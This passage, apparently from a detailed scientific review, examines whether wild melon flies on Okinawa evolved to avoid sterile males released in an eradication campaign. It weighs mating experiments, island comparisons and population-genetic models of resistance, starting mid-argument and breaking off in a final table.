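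Iwahashi advised keeping release programs as short as possible, because artificial rearing would domesticate the flies and lower their quality. In a later chapter on the long Japanese program, Iwahashi added that continuous releases would select for females that discriminate strongly against sterile males.

### The conflicting field-cage result

Koyama, Nakamori and Kuba (1986), in *Mating Behavior of Wild and Mass-Reared Strains of the Melon Fly*, found that the two strains mated at random overall, with no sign of sexual isolation. The researchers released both strains on a non-host tree in a field cage. The factory flies began mating earlier, in brighter light, but both strains courted and mated mainly on the leaves. Koyama and colleagues thought this shared meeting place probably explained the random mating.

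Koyama and colleagues looked at which flies mated with which, whereas Iwahashi also looked at how the mating came about. If factory males mount often enough without courting, they can match the wild males' total number of matings even if they fail whenever they court. Random mating in the cage therefore does not rule out discrimination during courtship.

A cage also brings the sexes together. In the field, a sterile male has to survive, find a lek and hold a leaf against wild rivals before any female inspects him, and Iwahashi found factory males weak at that competition. The female can also fly away from a male she does not want. Soemori and colleagues had already shown that wild males do better in tests when the flies have more room. A field cage with a tree is far better than a small box, but it still confines the flies.

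The females may also have differed. Kasuya (1995), in *Incipient Post-Copulatory Isolation and Morphological Divergence in the Melon Fly, Bactrocera cucurbitae*, reports an unpublished laboratory finding by Nakamori that large females managed to mate with the males they preferred but small females did not. A test with small females could miss a real preference, and a test with old females might overstate how readily females accept males that do not court. Iwahashi's project was running when mass releases began on Okinawa Island in November 1986, after the field-cage study had come out. If some of the project's wild females came from the release area late in the project, selection might already have changed them.

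Shelly and McInnis (2015), in *Sterile Insect Technique and Control of Tephritid Fruit Flies*, offer a broader reason to doubt that factory males were badly handicapped. Melon fly courtship is very simple compared with that of the Mediterranean fruit fly, so factory rearing has less behaviour to disrupt. They report that sterile-to-wild ratios below 50 made close to 80 percent of melon fly eggs sterile, whereas the Mediterranean fruit fly needed ratios above 300. However, males that compete quite poorly could still produce the melon fly result. With a mating competitiveness of only 0.2, a ratio of 20 is enough to make 80 percent of matings sterile. The argument shows that melon fly releases can work well with imperfect males, but not that females cannot tell sterile males from wild ones.

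Iwahashi's finding and the field-cage result therefore conflict less than they seem to. Factory males likely differed from wild ones in ways females could detect, and were fairly likely to be at a disadvantage when they courted. The size of that disadvantage in the field is much less certain, because it depended on how often the males skipped courtship.

### Remating and the mixing of sperm

A female's chance of recovering fertility by remating depends partly on how long her first mating lasted. Melon flies stay joined for an average of 10 hours and 40 minutes, far longer than they need to transfer sperm.

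| Time since mating began | What the mating has achieved |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Almost no sperm has passed to the female; this is the minimum for fertilising any eggs |
| 80 minutes | Enough for a high proportion of her eggs to hatch |
| 2 hours | Transfer of a substance that stimulates egg-laying has begun |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | Females whose matings end by this point mate again one or two days later |
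| 4 hours | Transfer of the sperm and the egg-laying substance is complete |

The remaining hours of copulation seem to keep the female from mating again. Ito and colleagues found that long copulation suppressed remating whether or not the female had stored sperm, possibly because the male passes on a substance from his accessory glands. A sterile male could therefore in principle suppress remating as well as a wild one, despite his damaged sperm. In Iwahashi's project, however, females mated with mass-reared males remated sooner and more often than those mated with wild males.

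When a female remates, the sperm of both males mix in her storage organs. The Research Council reports that if the second mating follows immediately, the second male fertilises about half of her later eggs. The longer she waits to remate, the larger his share, because about 6 percent of the stored sperm disappear each day. After 12 days about half of the first male's sperm are left, so a second male who supplies as much as the first did will fertilise about two-thirds of her later eggs. If her first mate was sterile, the eggs she laid during those 12 days were wasted.

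Ito and Yamagishi (1989), in *Sperm Competition in the Melon Fly, Dacus cucurbitae*, mated females with normal and sterile males in both orders. The last male had the advantage and sterile sperm competed poorly, so remating with a normal male can restore a female's fertility. Mating with a sterile male after a normal one still reduced the number of eggs that hatched, provided the sterile male had not mated before. Sterile males that had used up their sperm had no effect, so the sterile sperm were responsible for the reduction.

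For this reason, mating more often does not necessarily increase the share of a female's eggs fertilised by wild males. If there were ten equally competitive sterile males for each wild one, and the sperm of two mates mixed equally, wild males would fertilise an average of 9 percent of the eggs of females that mated once. If every female mated twice at random, the average would still be 9 percent, because the second mate would be just as likely to be sterile as the first. If only the females that first mated with a sterile male mated again, it would rise to about 13 percent. The higher remating that Iwahashi observed after matings with factory males and the weakness of sterile sperm would both raise the average.

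Tests that count only first matings miss losses in male performance that appear when females mate again. In the Mediterranean fruit fly, Ramírez-Santos, Rendón Arana and colleagues found in *Effect of male age at the time of irradiation* that the age at which males were irradiated made no significant difference to their mating competitiveness. However, matings by males irradiated before they emerged as adults were less effective when the females later mated with fertile males.

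## The evidence that wild females changed

Wild females could recognise factory males by several cues, and females that refused them would have left more offspring, so it is reasonable to expect avoidance to evolve on Okinawa Island. The direct evidence that it did comes from a comparison with Ishigaki. By early 1989, melon flies in southern Okinawa Island had lived among sterile males for more than two years, while releases on Ishigaki had not yet begun.

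### The comparison with Ishigaki

Before comparing the islands, Hibino and Iwahashi studied how readily wild females accepted wild and mass-reared males (*Mating Receptivity of Wild Type Females for Wild Type Males*, 1989). In the same project, Iwahashi found that mass-reared males succeeded with wild females only when they skipped courtship. A preference test like the 1989 one can show that females prefer wild males, but not when the preference arose. Females may have disliked the mass-reared males' courtship from the start.

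The same two researchers' next paper, *Appearance of Wild Females Unreceptive to Sterilized Males on Okinawa Is.* (1991), compared Okinawan females with females from Ishigaki. The Okinawan females were less receptive to sterilised males, and the researchers proposed that the releases had caused the difference. Kasuya, who later worked on the same two populations, and later reviews describe the finding without giving the number of females, the places they came from or the share that mated. These accounts therefore don't show how large the difference was, and a slight shift among a few dozen females would be much weaker evidence than a large one among several hundred.

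Iwahashi's project ended with the 1988 fiscal year, in March 1989, and its final report already lists this second paper, so most of the data probably existed by then. The title listed there begins "Sterile male resistance wild females appeared", whereas the published title calls the females "unreceptive". The published wording is safer because a female is unreceptive if she refuses a male in a test, while calling her resistant implies that she inherited the tendency to refuse and that it weakens the campaign.

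Later writers have mostly been less careful. Kasuya still called the effect of the releases a hypothesis, and the Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries Research Council listed female resistance as one suspected cause of the sterile males' falling competitiveness. But *Release of genetically engineered insects* states as fact that wild females evolved to reject sterile males, citing a later review by Koyama and other members of the eradication project. Sutter and colleagues likewise cite the 1991 paper and a report on the Mediterranean fruit fly in Hawaii as findings that discrimination had evolved. None of these works adds a new test of female choice in melon flies, so the firmer wording does not reflect stronger evidence.

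The comparison had one important advantage over tracking the sterile males' success from year to year. If females from both islands meet the same factory males, a decline in the males cannot explain why one group refuses them more often. But the comparison works only if the two groups would have behaved alike without the releases. Kasuya's work is the best check on that assumption.

### Crosses between the two islands

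Kasuya used flies collected in May 1989 from Omoto and Mikawa on Ishigaki and from the central district of Okinawa Island. The prefecture's eradication office supplied the Okinawa flies. Kasuya bred both groups in the laboratory at 25°C, using the first generation of offspring for mating tests and the second for body measurements. Because the flies from both islands grew up under the same conditions, differences between them were probably genetic, although a wild mother's condition can still affect her offspring.

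For the mating tests, Kasuya put one unmated female and one unmated male in a small plastic cup, and tested 30 pairs for each of the four combinations of female and male origin. Kasuya checked the cups every night for 11 nights, collected eggs from the females that had mated, and counted how many hatched. About 10 percent fewer eggs hatched when the parents came from different islands, whichever island the mother came from. The two within-island crosses did not differ significantly.

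Kasuya then caged all the mated females from each cross together and counted again, with the same result. This second count is weaker evidence than its significance levels suggest, because the statistical test treated every egg as independent although many came from the same mother. But the first count also showed a significant difference in every comparison, so the reduction in hatching is probably real.

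Selection on Okinawa Island would have favoured females that avoided mating with sterile males, but there is no obvious reason why it should have made their eggs less compatible with sperm from Ishigaki. The reduced hatch suggests that the two populations had diverged for reasons unrelated to avoidance. If so, their females' preferences could have diverged for unrelated reasons too. Kasuya took the results as apparent support for the avoidance hypothesis, but the hatching result makes Ishigaki a less convincing control.

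The number of pairs that mated in the cups did not differ between the four crosses, so Okinawan females showed no general reluctance to mate and no aversion to unfamiliar wild males from Ishigaki. This makes it less likely that they rejected factory males merely because those males came from a different population. However, a test with 30 pairs per cross could easily miss a moderate difference, and a female confined with one male for 11 nights has little opportunity to be choosy. The females were also 18 to 28 days old, and older females more readily accept males that do not court.

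Kasuya's measurements showed that Okinawan flies were generally larger and that females exceeded males by a wider margin there:

| Trait | Sexes significantly larger on Okinawa | Was the difference between the sexes greater on Okinawa? |
|---|---|---|
| Wing length, first measure | Both | Yes (P = 0.021) |
| Wing length, second measure | Both | Yes (P = 0.003) |
| Width between the eyes | Females only | Yes (P = 0.0001) |
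| Tibia length of the middle leg | Males only | Not significantly (P = 0.093) |

Females' body proportions also differed between the islands. Kasuya compared six pairs of traits and found that the relationship between the traits differed for all six pairs in females but for only one in males. One might expect a change concentrated in females if the releases had put them under new pressure. Kasuya suggested a mechanism based on Nakamori's laboratory observation that only large females managed to mate with the males they preferred. Releasing sterile males would then favour large females, because they could act on their preference.

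The Research Council, however, reports that adult size had no effect on mating success in either sex. Both findings could be right, because Nakamori's observation was about which males a female mated with, not whether she mated. But the mechanism needs more support than one unpublished observation. Kasuya acknowledged that chance changes, a past population crash or selection unrelated to the releases could also explain the results.

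Kasuya's estimate of the speed of evolution does not link the body differences to the releases either. The island populations differed by less than three standard deviations in every trait. If they diverged over as many as 420 generations after separating, the change was less than 0.01 standard deviations per generation, which weak selection could produce. If a difference of nearly three standard deviations had arisen in the 20 or so generations after releases began, the change would have been about 0.15 per generation. With the heritability of 0.3 that Kasuya assumed, the parents of each generation would have had to exceed the population average by about half a standard deviation. This would require strong selection, so a slow divergence that began long before the releases is more plausible.

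### Founders and chance

The islands' fly populations had plenty of time to diverge. The Okinawan flies probably descended from flies that spread from Ishigaki by way of Miyako and Kume. Kasuya argued that migration between Miyako and Kume was rare, because the islands are more than 200 kilometres apart and the fly took 41 years to cross. At seven generations a year, up to 420 generations passed between 1929, when the fly reached Miyako, and the 1989 sampling, and only about 4 percent of those generations came after November 1986.

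Few flies may have made each crossing. They would have carried only a sample of the genes on the island they left, and choosier females could have been unusually common among them by chance (a founder effect). Kasuya thought it highly likely that the population had passed through such a bottleneck when it reached Kume. Trap records suggest that the fly was also scarce when it reached Okinawa Island. According to the Research Council, traps in the south caught 2.3 flies per thousand traps per day in November and December 1972, but 14,505 by the following October.

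Growth that fast limits further random change, because genetic drift is strongest while a population is small. But it also spreads across the island whatever genes the founders happened to have, so a preference common among the founders could still have been common when the releases began 14 years later.

The eradication campaign may have caused a second bottleneck. Kasuya's Okinawan flies were collected only two months before wild flies disappeared from the island. With so few breeding flies left, chance could have changed the population considerably in its last generations. Females sampled for the 1991 paper probably came from a somewhat larger population, but the campaign was targeting that population too.

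Okinawan females were choosier than females from the island without releases, as selection by sterile males predicts. This is only weak evidence for that explanation, because chance alone would have produced a difference in that direction half the time. Testing more females would give a more precise estimate of the difference between the islands, but the comparison would still include only one island with releases and one without.

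The island populations had also diverged in other ways. The Research Council reports that pupae from Kikai, in the Amami Islands, took a different length of time to develop than pupae from Ishigaki. Development time has no obvious connection with avoiding sterile males, and the difference suggests that variation between island populations was not unusual.

### Other pressures on the flies

The lure treatment that preceded the sterile releases is an unlikely explanation for choosier females. It favoured males that did not respond to cue-lure, which could have affected mating because males that eat cue-lure store a product of it in the gland that makes their pheromone. But the Research Council reported that researchers who tried to breed flies with a weaker response to cue-lure achieved only a small reduction, and that removing more than 90 percent of mature males in the field did not reduce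 the share of females that mated. Even if males had become hard to find, selection would have favoured females that accepted the first one they met.

The large number of released flies is a more plausible source of selection. Sutter and colleagues note that mass releases of males may make females more reluctant to mate. Such females would refuse more males of every kind, without being able to recognise the sterile ones. This would still be an evolved response to the releases, but it would harm the female more than recognising sterile males would, because she would lose fertile matings too. The Okinawan releases probably favoured this reluctance less than male-only releases would have, because they included sterile females. Staff had tried separating the sexes by the weight of the pupae but never used the method in the program. The mating rates in Kasuya's cups also give no sign of general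 reluctance.

A female might also become choosier through experience. Sutter and colleagues list both flexible behaviour and evolution as ways females can respond to released males. A wild-caught Okinawan female would have met far more factory males than one from Ishigaki, and might respond to them differently without inheriting a preference. Rearing the females' daughters away from factory males, as Kasuya did for the crosses, would rule out this explanation.

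Mating time could produce a difference between the islands without any change in female preference. Factory flies mated earlier than wild Okinawan flies, and the wild flies of Taiwan, which is close to Ishigaki, also mate early. If Ishigaki females became receptive earlier in the evening than Okinawan females, they would have accepted more factory males because their mating times overlapped.

Kasuya's measurements give this possibility some indirect support. In the laboratory selection lines that the Research Council describes, slow-developing flies were larger and mated later, so the larger Okinawan flies might also have mated later. Sterile males could also have favoured late mating, since a female that waited would meet fewer of them at their most active. Later mating on Okinawa Island would therefore fit both evolved avoidance and an older difference between the islands. Kasuya checked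 the pairs only once a night, so he could not distinguish early from late mating.

Finally, comparing two populations cannot establish which of them changed, and factory flies may have altered the Ishigaki population. The program's first factory was on Ishigaki, and Kakinohana describes staff flying pupae from there to Naha for irradiation, so the flies were still fertile when they left Ishigaki. Any that escaped before then could have bred with the wild population and passed on genes suited to the factory strain's courtship or schedule. Ishigaki females might then have become more receptive to factory males while Okinawan females stayed the same. However, there is no report of such escapes, and the later factory in Naha posed the same risk on Okinawa Island, where escapes would have reduced the difference that Hibino and Iwahashi found.

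### Discrimination before the releases

Wild females may already have favoured wild males before releases began on Okinawa Island in 1986, because most of the decline in the factory males' competitiveness had probably happened by then. The Research Council estimated that their field competitiveness had fallen to about 0.2 by the 18th factory generation, and Soemori and colleagues were already testing generations 33 to 41 by 1980. Evolution in Okinawan females after the releases began cannot explain this earlier decline.

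Poor-quality factory males cannot explain the difference between the islands if Hibino and Iwahashi offered both groups of females equally good ones. But the quality of factory flies varied with handling, as the trouble on Miyako had shown. If a batch was damaged before the Okinawan test but not before the Ishigaki test, the results could have differed even if the females did not. The difference might also have come from the wild males. If each group of females chose between factory males and wild males from their own island, the Okinawan females might have had more attractive wild males to choose from rather than stronger preferences.

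The field-cage study by Koyama and colleagues is the closest thing to a measurement from before the releases. It found random mating and was published in 1986, the year large releases began in southern Okinawa Island. The difference between this result and the 1991 result could be due to a change of method rather than to discrimination arising in between. Koyama and colleagues tested whether flies paired with their own strain, whereas the later work focused on whether wild females accepted sterilised males.

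An existing preference is also compatible with later evolution. Selection requires females that differ in how strongly they discriminate, and some of that variation probably existed before the first release. The releases could have made the choosier females more common without creating a new ability to recognise factory males. Evidence of discrimination before 1986 would therefore weaken the claim that choosy females first appeared during the campaign, but not the claim that their share increased.

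### Generations under selection

Some sterile flies flew to Okinawa Island from the releases on Kume long before the large releases on Okinawa began in November 1986. They were too few to matter among the island's wild flies, so it is sensible to count from the large releases. The comparison of females was probably complete by March 1989, 28 months after those releases began. The starting point for Kasuya's flies is less certain because staff extended the releases northwards in stages. The central district may have received its first large numbers of sterile flies in March 1987 or as late as January 1988.

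The length of a generation is also uncertain. Kasuya used seven generations a year and Kakinohana about eight, but the Research Council gives an average generation of 82.7 days at 27°C in the laboratory, or 4.4 a year. The higher counts reflect how quickly one generation can follow another. Evolution depends on the average age of parents, which is greater because females continue to lay eggs for weeks. Wild flies die younger than laboratory flies, which lowers that average, so the true number of generations a year probably lies between the lowest and highest figures below.

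| Okinawan flies tested | Period of exposure | At 4.4 generations a year | At 7 a year | At 8 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 paper, if collected in the south at the latest likely date | November 1986 to March 1989 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| Kasuya's sample, earlier start | March 1987 to May 1989 | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| Kasuya's sample, later start | January 1988 to May 1989 | 6 | 9 | 11 |

A simple calculation shows whether this is enough. Suppose a single gene makes a female twice as likely to accept a wild male as a sterile one when she meets both equally often. If there are r sterile males for each wild male, a female with the gene leaves w times as many offspring as one without it:

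w = 2(1 + r) / (2 + r)

Males also carry the gene but gain nothing from it, so selection acts only through mothers. If each offspring copies the gene from one parent or the other with equal probability, and p is the share of flies that carry it, the share in the next generation is:

p′ = ½ × wp / (1 − p + wp) + ½ × p

The number of generations before more than half the flies carry the gene depends heavily on how common it was at the start:

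| Sterile males per wild male | Starting from 1 percent | Starting from 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 generations | 15 generations |
| 10 | 14 generations | 7 generations |

Raising the ratio without limit would shorten the 14 generations only to 12, because a twofold preference can at most double a female's fertile matings. A stronger preference would spread faster. A preference that depended on many genes would spread differently, and flies arriving from areas without releases would slow its spread.

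There was therefore enough time for a noticeable change if sterile males greatly outnumbered wild ones and some females already avoided sterile males. There was probably too little time for a rare gene of this strength to become common where the ratio of sterile to wild males stayed near one. A new mutation, starting in a single fly, would have been even less likely to become common. If avoidance did evolve on Okinawa Island, it most likely evolved because preferences that some females already had became more common.

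### Tests that would have settled the question

The most direct test would have compared females from the same district before and after the releases. Researchers would have collected wild females in southern Okinawa Island before November 1986, reared their daughters away from factory males and recorded how often the daughters accepted sterile males. Repeating this every few months would have shown whether acceptance declined. Keeping the factory males comparable throughout would have been difficult because their strain kept changing. Testing females from a district without releases at the same time would have revealed any change in acceptance caused by the males.

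The campaign's release schedule provided such a district. In late 1987, flies in the south had been exposed to sterile males for about a year, while releases did not yet cover all of the north. Both populations descended from the recent invasion of Okinawa Island, so founder effects would explain a difference between them less easily than a difference between Okinawa and Ishigaki. Drift would also be a poor explanation if females had become less receptive first in the south and later in the north.

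Releases began in January 1990 on Ishigaki, whose flies had served as the control population. If sterile males had made Okinawan females choosier, Ishigaki females should then have started to change in the same way. Comparing them with earlier Ishigaki females would have provided a second test of the hypothesis. Neither Kasuya nor the Research Council reports such a follow-up.

Robinson and colleagues make heritable recognition a condition for resistance, but the comparison between the islands could not show that the difference was inherited. To show that, researchers would have had to breed from the flies. They could have crossed Okinawan and Ishigaki flies in both directions, reared the daughters together and offered them the same factory males. If daughters of Okinawan fathers and Ishigaki mothers were also choosier than pure Ishigaki females, neither the mother's condition nor the daughters'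 own experience could explain it. Comparing the daughters of unusually choosy and receptive females from the same island would also have shown how much of the variation was inherited.

Such tests need more flies than Kasuya had in each cross. If 40 percent of Ishigaki females and 20 percent of Okinawan females accepted a sterile male, researchers would need about 80 females from each island for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That was a modest number for a program that eventually released well over 100 million flies a week.

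Nobody can now run these tests on the original Okinawan population, because the campaign eradicated it. The current releases against *Zeugodacus tau* allow a similar study in a related fly. Researchers could still collect wild females from places the sterile males have not reached and compare their descendants with females from places where releases have gone on for a long time.

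## Why avoidance can spread and still fail to save the population

Wild melon flies disappeared from Okinawa Island about three years after the first large releases of sterile males, even though researchers were reporting at the time that females there had become choosier. A preference for wild males can become steadily more common in a population that is dying out, because it spreads if choosy females do better than other females. The population survives only if enough fertile males remain for all the females.

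### How strong a preference has to be

Let π stand for a female's preference. A female with π = 4 is four times as likely to accept a wild male as a sterile one when she meets both equally often, and a female with no preference has π = 1. With M wild males and S sterile males, the chance that her mating is fertile becomes

P = πM / (πM + S)

A fertile female leaves b daughters who survive to breed, so on average a female replaces herself when bP is at least 1. Substituting the formula for P gives bπM ≥ πM + S. The smallest preference that satisfies this is

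π = S / [M(b − 1)]

In the earlier example, 9 million sterile males compete with 1 million wild ones and b is 5, so a female needs a preference of 2.25. The program releases the same number of sterile males every generation while the number of wild males falls. The required preference therefore rises to 4.5 after one generation, about 17 after two and about 237 after three. When only 50 wild males remain, it is about 45,000.

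If every female had a preference of 4 at the start, the population would grow by 54 percent in the first generation instead of halving. If only a few females had it, the population would still roughly halve, and in the next generation even the choosy females would no longer replace themselves. Once fewer than 562,500 wild males remain, a preference of 4 cannot sustain the population even if every female has it.

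### A growing share of a shrinking population

Bull and Gomulkiewicz analysed this process in *The sterile insect technique is protected from evolution of mate discrimination*. Their models use the same kind of inheritance as the earlier calculation for Okinawan females, with a single gene that affects only the females' preference. Their appendix, *Formal equations for resistance evolution under the sterile insect technique*, includes a version with separate generations, which can be applied to the example. Suppose 1 percent of the wild flies carry a gene for π = 4:

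| Generation | Wild females | Share with the preference | Number with the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 510,000 | 2% | 10,200 |
| 2 | 144,000 | 4% | 6,200 |
| 3 | 12,700 | 9% | 1,200 |
| 4 | 114 | 19% | 22 |

The population dies out in the fifth generation, just as it would without the gene. The gene's share roughly doubles each generation because choosy females have three to four times as many fertile matings as the others. But the number of choosy females rises only once, by about 2 percent, and then falls.

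The population falls because all the females depend on the same wild males. Most of those males are sons of females that don't avoid sterile males. As these females lose fertile matings, they produce fewer and fewer sons, which leaves fewer fertile males for the choosy females a generation later. By contrast, a fly that can break down an insecticide survives however many other flies die, though it still has to find a mate to reproduce.

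Evolutionary rescue occurs when a declining population survives because a heritable trait spreads fast enough to stop the decline. Bull and Gomulkiewicz point out that rescue from sterile males depends on the whole population, since any fertile male can help any female avoid a sterile mating. Flies without the avoidance trait therefore help the females that have it while such flies are numerous, and rescue becomes harder as they disappear.

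New mutations are unlikely to arrive in time. In the example, a single mutation would have to raise a female's preference from 1 to more than 2.25 for her to replace herself, and a larger release of sterile males would require a larger increase. *Evolutionary decay and the prospects for long-term disease intervention* adds that a rapidly shrinking population produces fewer and fewer mutations that could help it.

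### Simulations close to the threshold

In their main simulations, Bull and Gomulkiewicz let births and deaths happen continuously and added crowding, which limited the population to 1 million flies. They started with 330,000 wild females, the same number of wild males and 3 million sterile males. They set b at 10 and the choosy females' preference at 4.

When 0.91 percent of the females were choosy, their number rose at first and then fell, and the population died out. When 3.03 percent were choosy, they multiplied fast enough to stop the decline, and the population recovered. Raising the number of sterile males by 5 percent, to 3.15 million, caused extinction again.

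The outcome was this sensitive because the original release was barely large enough. At the start, a female without the preference left an average of 0.99 breeding daughters, so the population was only just declining. A choosy female left about three, but even this advantage did not save the population when choosy females were rare.

However, the share of choosy females a pest population needs to survive can be much higher than 3 percent. In the running example, the program releases more than twice the minimum number of sterile males. By the same calculation as in the table, about a third of the flies would have to carry the gene at the start for the population to survive.

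The gene also spread faster in the simulated population that died out than in the one that recovered. Once that second population had recovered, crowding limited how many offspring each female could add, which reduced the advantage of avoiding sterile males. A rapid rise in avoidance is therefore not a sign that a program is about to fail.

### Keeping the ratio constant

A program can use fewer sterile flies through proportional release, which reduces releases as the pest declines to keep the sterile-to-wild ratio the same. Unlike under the constant release in the example, the required preference then also stays the same, so a female who can replace herself in the first generation can do so in every later one.

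If the program in the example held the ratio at nine sterile males to each wild one, a female with a preference of 4 would leave an average of 1.54 breeding daughters each generation. The population would still shrink at first, because few females would have the preference. In the seventh generation, when half the flies carried the gene, it would reach a low of about 35,000 males. It would then grow, whereas under constant release it would already have died out.

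Eradicating these flies at a fixed ratio would take more than π(b − 1) sterile males for each wild male, or more than 16 in the example. Releasing a constant number of sterile males exceeds that ratio after one generation.

Bull and Gomulkiewicz found the same contrast. The population that had died out under constant release never fell below 100,000 when they held the ratio at its initial value. When they raised the ratio to nearly 36, the population fell rapidly, but each choosy female could still leave about 1.01 breeding daughters, so a small choosy population persisted and slowly grew. A program in this position would appear successful until nearly all the flies without the preference were gone. Its staff probably could not have known at the outset that rare choosy females existed.

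Proportional release does not guarantee that a rare preference will save the population. Rare carriers mate mostly with flies that lack the gene, so only half of a choosy female's daughters inherit it. Some daughters of other females inherit it from their fathers, but those females have fewer fertile matings. Bull and Gomulkiewicz give an example with b = 2, a preference of 2.5 and about two sterile males for each wild one. A population of only carriers would grow by 11 percent a generation. But carriers decline in number until they make up half the population, and a small population could die out before then.

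Watkinson-Powell and Alphey (2017), in *Resistance to genetic insect control*, explain that earlier models of resistance assumed proportional release partly because it originally let modellers calculate changes in gene frequency without tracking population size. They acknowledge that proportional release may be difficult in practice. Matching each release to the wild population would require an accurate count every generation, but a program that cut its releases whenever trap catches fell would come close.

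### Stopping too early

A program that stops before the last flies are gone and restarts when they return also favours resistance. Bull and Gomulkiewicz simulated releases that stopped when ten or fewer wild females remained and resumed when there were more than 1,000. Each round suppressed the flies, but choosy females made up a larger share each time and eventually outnumbered the others. Even after several rounds, the population collapsed if releases then continued without a break.

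In the running example, this can eventually defeat a release of fixed size. Suppose the program stops in the fourth generation, when about 100 males remain, and the population recovers to 1 million. The second round starts with the gene's share at 19 percent instead of 1 percent, and it takes six generations instead of four to reduce the population to about 100 males. By then, 88 percent of the flies carry the gene. If the program stops again and the population recovers, the same release of 9 million males can no longer suppress it, and the wild population grows by about 40 percent in the first generation of the third round.

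This calculation assumes that the gene does not reduce its carriers' reproductive success when there are no sterile males, so its share does not change during the recovery. If choosy females mated later or sometimes failed to mate, the share would fall between rounds. A long pause, but not a short one, might then undo some of the evolution.

### Common and absolute preferences

Bull and Gomulkiewicz note that females may have evolved to avoid males of the wrong species or strain before a program begins, which could provide a basis for avoiding sterile males. How much this matters depends on how common the preference is.

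A preference that every female already has cannot spread further, and it has the same effect as poor mating competitiveness in the sterile males. If all the females in the example had a preference of 5, the program would need more than 20 million sterile males instead of 4 million to start a decline. That would be expensive, but the staff would discover the problem early, and the number required would not rise as the population evolved. A mixed population is easier to misjudge, because the releases suppress it at first and the choosy females become more common later.

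Kuriwada, Kumano and colleagues (2014), in *Female preference did not evolve under laboratory conditions*, let mass-reared females of a related fruit fly, *Bactrocera latifrons*, choose between fertile and sterile males for 12 generations. The females did not evolve a preference for fertile males, nor did they remate more often after mating with sterile ones. This is limited evidence about wild melon flies. If the fertile males also came from mass-reared stock, the two groups differed only in the effects of radiation, so females could not have recognized sterile males by a song altered by mass rearing. Twelve generations may also be too few if choosy females were rare at the start.

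An absolute preference would be much more dangerous to a program because, in the model, no number of sterile males could suppress the females that have it. Such a female never accepts a sterile male, so her π is infinite and her chance of a fertile mating is 1. In the example, the number of flies carrying a gene for this preference would more than double each generation, even if only 1 percent of the flies carried it at the start.

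Bull and Gomulkiewicz consider this unlikely because mate preferences within a species are usually a matter of degree, and they see no obvious way for an absolute preference to evolve before sterile releases begin. Even a female with one would need to find a wild male. When sterile males outnumber wild ones by thousands to one, she might die before meeting a male she would accept.

### Migration

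Wild flies arriving from elsewhere can sustain a pest population without making its females choosier. The arrivals include fertile males and some females that have already mated. If they come from a place without sterile releases, few carry a gene for avoidance, so they also dilute any preference evolving locally.

Bull and Gomulkiewicz simulated an island that received migrants from a mainland where 0.91 percent of the flies were choosy, this time with a preference of 2. With 1,031 migrants per generation, the island population collapsed, and most of the few remaining flies were new arrivals. The share of choosy flies settled at 3.2 percent and stayed there for 2,000 generations.

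The population survived with 3,506 migrants per generation, about 1 percent of its initial size, even though the share of choosy females reached only 4.3 percent. Its survival depended on these females' preference, because the population collapsed when they had none. But the releases were again barely large enough to cause a decline, and Bull and Gomulkiewicz say they do not know how sensitive these results are to the details of the model.

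In some newer methods, the released insects dilute resistance. In *Modeling resistance to genetic control of insects*, Alphey, Bonsall and Alphey (2011) studied males carrying an engineered lethal gene. Offspring that can resist the lethal gene survive, but they also inherit a susceptible version of the resistance gene from their released father, which can slow or prevent the spread of resistance. The offspring of irradiated males die as embryos, so only wild immigrants can dilute avoidance of irradiated males.

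Migration in both directions complicates this, because the untreated population can also acquire resistance, unlike the mainland in Bull and Gomulkiewicz's simulation. Watkinson-Powell and Alphey modelled two equal-sized populations that exchanged flies, with engineered males released into only one. Migration could raise or lower resistance in both populations, depending on how well resistance worked, how much it reduced fitness and how many flies moved. The untreated population can supply susceptible flies at first, but it may also receive resistant flies and later send some back.

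### What the models leave out

In Bull and Gomulkiewicz's models, a single gene controls the preference, each fly has one copy of it, and there are always as many wild males as wild females. A preference that depended on many genes would change more gradually. Bull and Gomulkiewicz expect their argument to hold for more complex genetics, but they did not simulate it. They also treat the number of sterile males as fixed and do not allow for sterile males dying sooner than wild ones. They warn in the appendix that this would matter in designing field trials, although it should not affect the general pattern.

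Apart from the simulations with migration, the models also assume that all the flies mix freely. On a real island, some wild flies may live where sterile males seldom reach them. These refuges prevent a complete collapse and give choosiness more time to spread nearby. But flies inside a refuge gain little from being choosy, so those that leave may make the preference less common outside. Leaving refuges out makes eradication look easier, but it could make avoidance look either more or less likely to evolve.

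The formula assumes that every female mates and that her preference affects only which kind of male she mates with. This makes resistance look easier to evolve than it probably is. A real female who refuses one male after another loses time and may die before she mates. Both problems would grow as sterile males became more numerous, so a choosy population would be less likely to survive a large release than the formula predicts.

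How the simulations model crowding may have the opposite effect. In them, choosy females lose their advantage as the population approaches the limit of its food supply. If crowding instead kills larvae after they hatch, choosy females still place more larvae in each crowded fruit and keep their advantage. Selection for avoidance could then be strong in a dense population even when the releases hardly reduced the population. Bull and Gomulkiewicz mention that a different model of crowding might give different results.

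### The 1990 melon fly simulation

Japanese researchers considered this problem during the Okinawa campaign. The target of 4 million flies a week for Kume came partly from *A Model of Sterile Insect Release for Eradication of the Melon Fly* (Ito 1977), which combined limited population growth with the chance distribution of fertile and sterile matings. *Sexual Competitive Ability of Mass-Reared Males and Mate Preference in Wild Females* (Tsubaki and Bunroongsook 1990) later simulated both a decline in the factory males' competitiveness and the evolution of preference in wild females.

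They found that lower-quality males made the releases substantially less effective, but that evolving preference had only a slight effect. They concluded that a program would need to release more sterile males to overcome the preference, but that it did not appear to be a serious obstacle to eradicating the melon fly.

In the formula, a preference of 4 is equivalent to sterile males having a quarter of normal competitiveness. An evolving preference protects the population less, probably because it starts with a few females, whereas poor competitiveness affects every mating from the first release. If all the sterile males in the running example had a quarter of normal competitiveness, the wild population would grow. If 1 percent of the flies carried a gene for a preference of 4, 114 males would remain after four generations instead of 50, and the population would still die out in the fifth.

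Tsubaki and Bunroongsook published their conclusion before the campaign had eradicated the fly from the Yaeyama Islands, so it has some value as a prediction. But their result depends on how quickly preference could evolve in the simulation. A population in which many females were already choosy would have been harder to suppress.

### The conditions on Okinawa Island

Some of the conditions that favour resistance were clearly absent on Okinawa Island. The evidence for others is indirect:

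| Condition favouring resistance | What happened on Okinawa Island | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer releases as wild flies decline | Staff set weekly numbers for each area and added to them | Documented |
| Stopping and restarting before eradication | The published schedule shows increases and no interruption | Documented |
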